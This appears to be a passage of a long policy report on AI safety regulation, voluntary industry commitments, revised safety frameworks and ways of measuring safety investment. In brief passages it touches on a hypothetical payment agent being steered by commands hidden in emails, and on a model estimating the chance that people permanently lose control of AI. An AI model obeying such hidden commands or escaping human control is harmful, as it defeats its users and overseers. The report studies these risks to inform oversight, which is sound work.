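It began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June, shortly after Illinois lawmakers passed their bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). That draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Roll Call, 2026). Trahan's office confirmed that these laws included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

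By July the sponsors had narrowed the override to the catastrophic-risk issues the bill covers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this addressed the main concern of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that now supports the bill. AB 2013 would presumably survive, since the training data summaries it requires aren't mainly about catastrophic risk.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July version. Like SB 53, that version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, requires transparency reports and makes large developers publish a framework. It goes further than SB 53 in three ways. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Large developers would have to undergo an annual independent audit and publish it with redactions. The very largest would also have to retain a licensed evaluator, who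 could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate.

The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. This would include a laboratory that has raised billions but sells very little, and so would not be subject to SB 53's main duties. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

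If Marlow's developer had spent $3 billion, it would be in the large tier but not the top one. An auditor would check whether it had followed its framework, but no licensed evaluator would have to judge whether its safety measures were adequate. The new minimum requirements would therefore matter a great deal, because they would set the least that the developer could commit to in its framework.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

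### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act in several respects, including nearly identical harm thresholds and a 72-hour deadline for evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk.

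| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Register with the department, without a licence |
| Blocking a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary issues an order, which the developer can challenge | The department must first persuade a federal court |
| State laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Overrides those on catastrophic risk | Overrides some of them |

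In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would bar every other agency or official from suspending such a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The FRONTIER Act also restricts other federal officials, but only where the grounds are an imminent catastrophic risk, and in return it lets the Commerce Secretary act much faster. Hashim's argument is therefore stronger against Anthropic's draft than against the FRONTIER Act, though a court hearing would also protect developers from a government that wanted to block a model for political reasons.

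The difference in licensing matters more for the quality of evidence. Stanciuc quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator's pay can't depend on the result, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Licensing would help only if the government were willing to revoke the licences of bad evaluators.

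Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answers that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so lawmakers could treat a weak draft as a starting point. Anthropic called the draft's part on state laws "not precise enough" and has told lawmakers that it will rewrite it.

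### The dispute over state laws

In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Its later draft is consistent with that position only if the draft counts as rigorous, which its critics deny.

The White House wants a national standard that is "minimally burdensome" for AI companies and overrides state regulation. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the White House published a framework for this standard in March 2026, after Congress had twice failed to override state AI laws. The law firm White & Case reports that federal agencies have filed motions to intervene in lawsuits against state AI laws.

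*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Later that month, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

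A federal law that overrides state rules could still let the public read more. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would replace California's rules with broader ones that give the public access to audit reports, which SB 53 doesn't require. But states couldn't add stronger disclosure rules on catastrophic risk if the federal ones were weak or the Commerce Department enforced them badly. State attorneys general could opt in to help enforce the federal rules. The tradeoff would be worse if the national law relied on weak evaluators, because states couldn't require better ones.

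None of these bills had become law by early December. Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the July terms may change. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Uuk notes that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. That may help Trahan's version, but President Trump could still veto it.

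## Voluntary commitments and international agreements

Laws cover only some developers and some risks, so much of what the public learns about AI tests still depends on companies' voluntary promises. Governments have collected several sets of these promises since 2023. Many are so vague that it is hard to tell what would count as breaking them.

### Pledges, reporting schemes and treaties

A pledge is a public statement of what a company will do. A developer that pledges to test every new model for biological risks and then releases one untested faces no penalty, and outsiders may never find out.

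Under a reporting scheme, companies answer set questions about what they do. Marlow's developer would break the scheme by not answering or by giving false answers, but it could comply by truthfully reporting that it runs no biological tests.

A treaty creates duties for countries. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, commits the countries that ratify it to adopt measures for assessing and reducing AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention wouldn't bind Marlow's developer directly, though a national law that puts it into effect could. The convention also doesn't name any test that a developer must run.

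### What developers have promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, two of which mainly concern evaluation. Companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts red-team major new models for risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias. They also agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, including its limitations, the safety evaluations they ran and the results of adversarial tests. They can leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish. The commitments don't include disclosing the prompts, settings or version tested.

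The original commitments covered only models more powerful than the "current industry frontier". It isn't clear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each release. If it meant the date of each release, Marlow's developer could release a model slightly weaker than the market leader without having to publish a report. The September 2023 version instead compared each model with the company's own best model.

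Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but it is unclear from the text whether a state law such as SB 53 would count.

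The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) focused more on what companies do with test results. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to assess whether their models had crossed them, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

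Sixteen companies signed at first, including xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu. The total later reached 20, including two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had not published a framework by November 2025, including all three Chinese signatories. This breach is unusually clear because the companies had promised a specific document by a specific deadline.

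Most of the other Seoul commitments are harder to break because they leave companies discretion. Companies can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if the harm from revealing commercial secrets would outweigh the benefit to society, and they make that judgement themselves. Their approaches "may evolve" as long as they publish their reasons.

In Seoul, twenty-seven countries and the EU, but not China, set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds before the French summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. The joint guidance that government evaluators published in July 2026 still contained no such thresholds. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China declined to sign the Seoul Declaration but signed the one in Paris. The US and UK signed the Seoul Declaration but not the Paris one.

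The G7's Hiroshima process combines a pledge with a reporting scheme. Its 2023 code of conduct has 11 commitments, but companies haven't formally signed them as they did the White House commitments. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire based on the code. Companies describe how they identify and evaluate risks, among other things, and the OECD publishes the answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first round, but Meta and xAI did not. Readers can compare the companies' accounts of their practices question by question, but not their test scores, because each company still chooses its own tests and how much detail to give.

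At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, leading American developers and Indian companies such as Sarvam voluntarily committed to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, and to strengthen tests of how well their systems work in different languages and cultures. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the US, the UK and China, endorsed a separate non-binding declaration.

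The usage information would help outsiders calculate failure rates only if it included the total amount of use, not just a breakdown of conversations by country or occupation.

### Did companies keep their White House commitments?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the original text. Their only evidence was what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, agreed 75.6% of the time and settled their disagreements with their colleagues.

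The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Companies did much better at describing their models than at reporting safety tests:

| What the company reported | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| The model's capabilities | 16 |
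| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Risks to society, such as bias | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial tests | 5 |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for safety evaluations, but only Anthropic and OpenAI also earned the point for adversarial tests. Amazon didn't because it described its red-teaming methods without giving the results. Even a company with both points may not have published enough for anyone to repeat its tests, since the commitments don't require it to.

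If the researchers found no public evidence, the company scored zero. This is reasonable for the reporting commitment, because a company whose model was in scope broke its promise if it published nothing. It is harder to justify for the other seven, which companies could fulfil in private. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies making high-profile promises should show how they keep them.

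The problem is clearest for the commitment to protect model weights from theft, because a detailed account of the protections might help a thief. In the study's abstract, eleven companies score zero on this commitment and the average is 17%. The average in the body is 23%, and the whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets no points in the abstract and full marks in the body.

The scoring also favoured companies that didn't make audio or images by automatically giving them full marks for labelling AI-generated content. Excluding that commitment would lower the overall average from 53% to 47%.

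The study therefore measures public evidence of compliance better than compliance itself. It also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because companies might have published the same reports anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them, and that companies report after six months what they did for each one.

### How developers rewrote their safety frameworks

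The Seoul commitments left most of the detail to each company's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close many of the gaps with practices their peers already use.

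Frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and define thresholds with unmeasurable words such as "severe". A company can then decide almost anything without clearly breaking its own rules. The scores cover only the frameworks' contents, so they don't measure whether a company does more or less in practice. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their frameworks, though Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission such reviews.

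Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. The best-known change came later, on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its original 2023 policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that policy had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Firstpost reported that Anthropic removed the promise to pause because of what it called "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

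Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard the change to Anthropic's policy as a broken commitment. Anthropic can reply that it had always planned to update the policy, and that it announced the change and gave reasons, as the Seoul commitments require. It could also argue that pausing while others continued would help less careful rivals. But competition was the most likely reason a company would want to continue after promising to stop, so a promise that gives way to competition offers little protection when people would most need it.

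In return, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules for publishing risk reports and for outside reviews of them. The change therefore left outsiders with more evidence about risk but a weaker promise about what Anthropic would do in response. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, so citations need to give the version.

A clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system first, according to *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, a site critical of the industry. When OpenAI introduced the clause in 2025, it said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce any adjustment. Two companies with such clauses could each cite the other's release as a reason to lower their own requirements.

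Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after GPT-6 Astra approached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. New monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. A company may learn something from a dangerous model that justifies changing its rules, but if a threshold's definition changes just as a model reaches it, outsiders need both versions to tell whether the model would have passed under the old one.

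Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and several of the seven reviewers share its concerns, so their grades are open to dispute. But readers can check the claim about pauses by comparing the companies' old and new frameworks.

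Anthropic then paused, although no promise required it to. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company stopped the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. A company that drops a commitment to pause can evidently still pause, but because Anthropic chose the terms itself, it can change them.

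### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, with the US voting against. The panel reviews existing research, much as the *International AI Safety Report* does. It can't require a developer to test a model or hand over records.

The dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society, but creates no duties for any of them. Its first meeting was in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. Axios reports that Secretary-General António Guterres warned in Geneva that this might be the last generation able to set the terms on which people and machines coexist. Agreement on those terms looks distant. The main obstacle seems to be the divide between the US and China, which a Brookings briefing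 from that month, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), describes as growing.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. Britain hopes to negotiate it while chairing the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

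- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham told a committee of MPs that the principles were the start of a conversation, and suggested that the experts might work inside AI companies. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs, pointed out that Anthropic had just redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, and asked whether companies would accept the principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), but that does not mean companies would agree to let outsiders publish what they find.

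Britain's AISI tests models before release but has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The government nevertheless plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks fail, AISI will still depend on companies to share their models voluntarily.

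The US may also object. In September a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The compact might avoid that objection by relying on existing institutes such as AISI and CAISI, but the G20 works by consensus, so any member could still block it.

### More public or more comparable?

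Most of these agreements could make more test results public, but very few would help a reader compare one developer's results with another's.

| Agreement | What it could make public | Would it make test results comparable? |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Reports on major new models | No, because companies choose their own tests |
| Seoul commitments | Safety frameworks and thresholds | No, because companies set their own thresholds |
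| Hiroshima reporting | Answers to the same questions | No, though it makes practices easier to compare |
| New Delhi commitments | Information on usage and more tests across languages | Only if developers run the same tests |
| UN panel and dialogue | Reviews of research | Not directly |
| Manchester Compact | Risks and incidents | Only if its standards specify common tests and settings |

The Manchester Compact has the best chance, because AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. A standard that only required developers to disclose their biology tests would repeat the White House approach. To make the results comparable, a standard would have to specify the questions, the scoring rule and how developers report elicitation.

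Shared thresholds like those governments promised in Seoul would also need shared tests. Suppose Marlow's developer and a rival both agreed to add safeguards when a model scored 50% on the Virology Capabilities Test. If they used different versions of the test, one might have to add safeguards and the other might not, even if their models were equally capable. OpenAI's o3 scored above 50% on the easier version and below 50% on the harder one.

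## How investment in safety is measured

None of these agreements requires developers to spend a set amount on safety. People compare how seriously companies take safety by looking at research budgets, staff numbers, computing power, published papers or expert grades. A company can do well on one measure and badly on another, partly because there is no agreed definition of safety work.

Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that a developer devotes to reducing the risks of its systems. These inputs are distinct from activities, such as running tests and writing papers, and from results, which are reductions in risk.

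Suppose Marlow's developer spends $5 million on preventing wrong payments. Its staff run 40 tests and publish three papers, and the share of payments that go wrong falls from 2% to 1%. The $5 million is the investment, the tests and papers are activities, and the lower error rate is the result. A rival might achieve the same reduction for $1 million by making users approve every payment. Its product would be just as safe in this respect, even though it invested less.

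Most people care about the results of safety investment, which are very hard to measure when the risk is a rare disaster. Inputs are easier to add up once someone has decided what to include.

### What counts as safety work

The definition depends on the purpose of the work, and a lot of work at an AI company has more than one purpose.

Security spending, for example, is hard to classify as safety investment. Protecting Marlow's model from theft reduces risk, because a thief could run it without its filters. But the developer would protect such a valuable asset even if it were harmless. The developer could count only the extra protection it added because the model is dangerous, though it would then have to guess what it would have spent otherwise.

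Content moderation reduces an AI system's risks only when it deals with the system's output or how people use it. Checking Marlow's answers and banning customers who use it for fraud both do this, but deleting abusive posts from the company's customer forum doesn't, because people wrote them. For a company like Meta, which runs social networks and also builds models, this distinction could affect how a lot of money is classified. Moderation is also mostly a running cost, so it wouldn't appear in a figure for safety's share of the research budget.

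Training a model to follow instructions is harder to classify. It makes Marlow less likely to pay an invoice that the user told it to ignore, but it also makes Marlow more useful, which is probably the main reason developers do it. It could even make Marlow more helpful to a fraudster. If developers counted all of this training as safety work, nearly all of them would appear to invest heavily in safety. Training Marlow to ignore commands hidden in emails is easier to justify as safety work, although customers would pay for that too.

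Some safety research also improves capability. If researchers find a way to catch Marlow's mistakes halfway through a long task, Marlow becomes safer, and its developer can sell it for longer tasks. The developer could count all, half or none of the cost of this research as safety spending, but there is no obvious reason to prefer half. Listing such projects separately would be more useful, because readers could decide whether to include them.

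### How the definition can reverse a ranking

Two hypothetical companies, Firm A and Firm B, each spend $2 billion a year on research. Firm A reports $100 million of safety spending, counting only work on finding and preventing dangerous behaviour. Firm B reports $300 million, but only $80 million of that is for the same kind of work. The rest is $130 million for training models to follow instructions and $90 million for security.

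| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending, by the firm's own definition | $100 million | $300 million |
| Share of research budget | 5% | 15% |
| Safety spending, by Firm A's definition | $100 million | $80 million |
| Share of research budget | 5% | 4% |

Firm A and Firm B both reported their safety spending truthfully, but they defined it differently. Firm B reported three times as much as Firm A, but by Firm A's definition it spent 20% less.

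Readers could work this out only because Firm B published a breakdown. They still can't compare the firms by Firm B's definition, because Firm A hasn't disclosed what it spends on security and instruction training. Firm A spends more than Firm B by Firm A's definition, but it spends more by Firm B's definition only if that undisclosed amount is over $200 million.

### Money and staff

Real accounts are less helpful than Firm B's. Epoch AI, a research group, divided the expenses of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into computing power for research and development (R&D), other computing power, staff and everything else. Its figures for Anthropic came from press reports, which implied total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025, and it couldn't separate the company's staff costs. None of the categories is for safety. A safety researcher's salary is part of staff costs, and the chips the researcher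 uses are part of R&D computing power.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest records that companies could keep. They want to track how far AI is taking over AI research, so they didn't design their 14 metrics to measure safety investment, but three of them come close:

| Metric | What it covers | Main problem as a measure of safety investment |
|---|---|---|
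| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers, by team | Leaves out legal, operational and product staff, some of whom do safety work |
| Distribution of computing power | Amounts used for pre-training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers and so on | Has no category for safety |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all R&D spending | Covers how companies do research, not what it is for |

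Headcount is probably the easiest measure to collect. Personnel departments already have the numbers, and outsiders can estimate some of them from sites such as LinkedIn. But headcount is becoming a worse guide to how much work gets done. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A safety team of ten people who each direct many AI agents might get more done than a team of 50 did a year earlier. Judged by headcount, investment would appear to have been cut sharply, because most of the new spending would be on computing power.

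Companies may not want to publish these figures. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of computing power as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. They suggest that companies report it to governments in confidence, with perhaps only an industry-wide total made public. If companies added a safety category, that total would show whether computing power for safety was keeping up with other uses, but it wouldn't help anyone compare individual companies. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies may classify the same work differently, and that outsiders may find it hard to verify figures that companies collect themselves.

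### Computing power

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that would let the public follow AI development, including how companies allocate computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the figure Anthropic published for 13–20 July, when safety work used about 6% of the computing power the company devoted to AI R&D.

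The figure is safety's share of the computing power Anthropic used for research, not of its total computing power. If research used 70% of the total, safety would have used about 4% of the total. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that the figure also covers only one week and relies on best-effort labels. It would not include a large safety experiment that ended on 12 July.

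According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that the 6% doesn't represent its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. This is fair, since a researcher who spends a month reading Marlow's transcripts draws a salary but uses few chips. A developer whose safety team mostly retrains models could therefore report a higher percentage than Anthropic with a smaller team and budget.

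Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more thorough system. Each company would log all its computing work in GPU-hours (one hour of work by one chip), along with details such as the job type and the model involved. It would then classify the work as capability research or something else and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen want to verify that companies have slowed down, and they think their basic method would be too easy to cheat. They argue that extra checks could reduce the error to as low as about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead.

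That might be accurate enough for their purpose, because in their example capability research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, which would be obvious despite the error. But if they mean six percentage points, the error would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety figure. Their main division also groups safety research with serving customers, so a company could cut capability research without doing any more safety work.

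### Promises and targets

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of computing power in July 2023, when it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI that is much smarter than people. Because the pledge did not cover computing power acquired later, OpenAI could keep it in full while devoting a tiny share of its later resources to the problem. If OpenAI's total doubled every year and the pledged amount stayed the same, the pledge would equal 10% of the total after one year and 1.25% after four.

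OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This suggests the pledge wasn't working as intended, but it doesn't show how much computing power the team received or whether other safety teams got the rest.

Gan cites a 2024 article in *Science* in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued that safety and ethical use should get at least a third of AI R&D budgets. For a firm with a research budget of $2 billion, a third would be about $667 million, far more than Firm A or Firm B reports even by its own definition. This target isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because it covers whole budgets, including salaries, and "ethical use" could include work that Anthropic didn't label as safety.

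### Counting publications

Outsiders can count a company's papers without its help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. One of Google's Gemini models used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety if its probability for that category rounded up to one. The study then estimated how the share of safety work had changed at each company.

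Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The author called the fall at Anthropic very robust and suggested that someone judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic level with OpenAI.

These trends are weak evidence about investment. The author thinks the biggest fault is that each item counts the same, even though a post on a company's front page is very different from a paper in a long index. A falling share also doesn't necessarily mean less safety work. If a company publishes 20 safety posts every year while its total output grows from 25 posts to 50, safety's share falls from 80% to 40%. The author accepts that something like this may have happened at Anthropic, whose product teams have become more vocal.

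The choice of sources causes other problems. Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the count seems to have missed. Google DeepMind's index includes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with chatbots, which lowers its safety share. Companies also keep secret much of what they learn about improving their best models, so safety probably makes up a larger share of what they publish than of what they do. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, about six a year, so reclassifying one post could change a typical year's safety share by about 17 percentage points.

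### What the AI Safety Index grades

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more thorough than the publication count, but it doesn't measure investment. The latest edition, published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, using public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

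| Company | Overall | Risk assessment (6 indicators) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information sharing (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
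| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers companies' plans and research for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival. It was the weakest area overall.

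Each of the top three companies scored best in information sharing, which was also the only area in which Mistral avoided an F. The ten indicators in this area include publishing system prompts and reporting serious incidents, which help outsiders check a company's claims. They also include answering the institute's own survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which makes a product safer.

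Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta stay in the same order if only the letter grades in the other five areas are averaged.

Disclosure probably has a larger effect on the grades through the evidence it gives reviewers for the other areas, because they can't give much credit for a test they have never heard of. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey and took the bottom four places. The grades don't distinguish between worse safety practices and work that the reviewers couldn't see.

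The current harms area comes closest to measuring results, since four of its nine indicators use safety benchmarks and another covers major incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba scored C- there, ahead of Meta's D-, yet Meta finished above them overall. Someone choosing a chatbot might care more about that area than about whistleblowing policies or safety frameworks. Readers can't reweight the indicators and recalculate the overall scores, because the reviewers graded whole areas and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. The Transparency Index, by contrast, gives a separate point for each indicator.

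None of the 37 indicators measures spending, staff numbers or computing power. The closest ones cover companies' technical safety research and their support for outside researchers, so two companies could receive the same grade while investing very different amounts.

### How much risk extra computing power might remove

Linking inputs to results requires an estimate of how much risk a given amount of safety work removes. Gan, an economist, estimates this with a model of a single company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At the start, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The company's total computing power doubles every six months.

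Gan assumes that this division leads to a 75% chance of a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of AI. That number comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate from data. Gan also tries a 25% chance.

In the model, safety research builds up knowledge, S, and the danger at any moment is multiplied by e⁻ˢ. Adding about 0.69 to S therefore halves all later danger. If s is safety's share of computing power, the speed of learning compared with the starting point is

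y(s) = ½ + ½√(s / 5%)

When safety's share of computing power is 5%, half of the company's learning needs no dedicated computing power, such as studying products already in use. The other half depends on computing power, with diminishing returns. Raising the share to 14.8%, nearly three times as much, therefore makes the company learn only about 36% faster (y ≈ 1.36).

If customers give up all of that extra computing power, their share falls to 35.2% and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. Giving safety 25.8% early on and 5% later takes the same amount from customers overall but lowers the chance further, to 52.1%, because early discoveries reduce the danger for the rest of the period.

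The company could instead take computing power from capability research. This gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also delays the benefits of better models. Gan finds that taking computing power from customers is better if customers could use more than 63.5% of the company's total once the period ends. Otherwise, capability research should contribute as well. Gan also favours slowing capability research if it starts with more than about 64% of computing power. Anthropic's October stock market filing implies that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan favours slowing its capability research. But that 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

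These results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet test. In the version of the model where the danger continues after the 18 months, giving safety 14.5% of computing power has almost no benefit, leaving the chance of catastrophe at 99.25%. Almost the same investment produces a large benefit in the other version.

Gan also examines safety research that improves capability, the hardest of the cases above to classify. A regulator might have to set the company's shares before knowing how safety research works. If safety work has no effect on capability, the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known in advance. If safety work also speeds up capability research, the difference can reach 5.9 points, because a regulator who knew this could have required more safety work at the same cost to customers.

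The model has only one company, so it leaves out how rivals would respond to that company's choices. It also assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its computing power and enforce the division. Anthropic states in its filing that it plans its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so a regulator trying to enforce Gan's division at Anthropic would have little to check beyond labels like those behind the 6% estimate.

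## Whether shared norms must come before comparing safety investment

If Anthropic and OpenAI both published exactly what they spend on safety, readers would know which company had spent more, but not which had removed more risk. According to one argument, nobody can compare the risk removed until developers share norms for evaluation and disclosure. The argument has four premises:

1. Comparing safety investments means comparing how much risk they remove.
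2. People observe that reduction mainly through evaluations.
3. Results from different developers are comparable only if their tests and reports have enough in common.
4. Developers won't converge on similar tests and reports without agreed norms.

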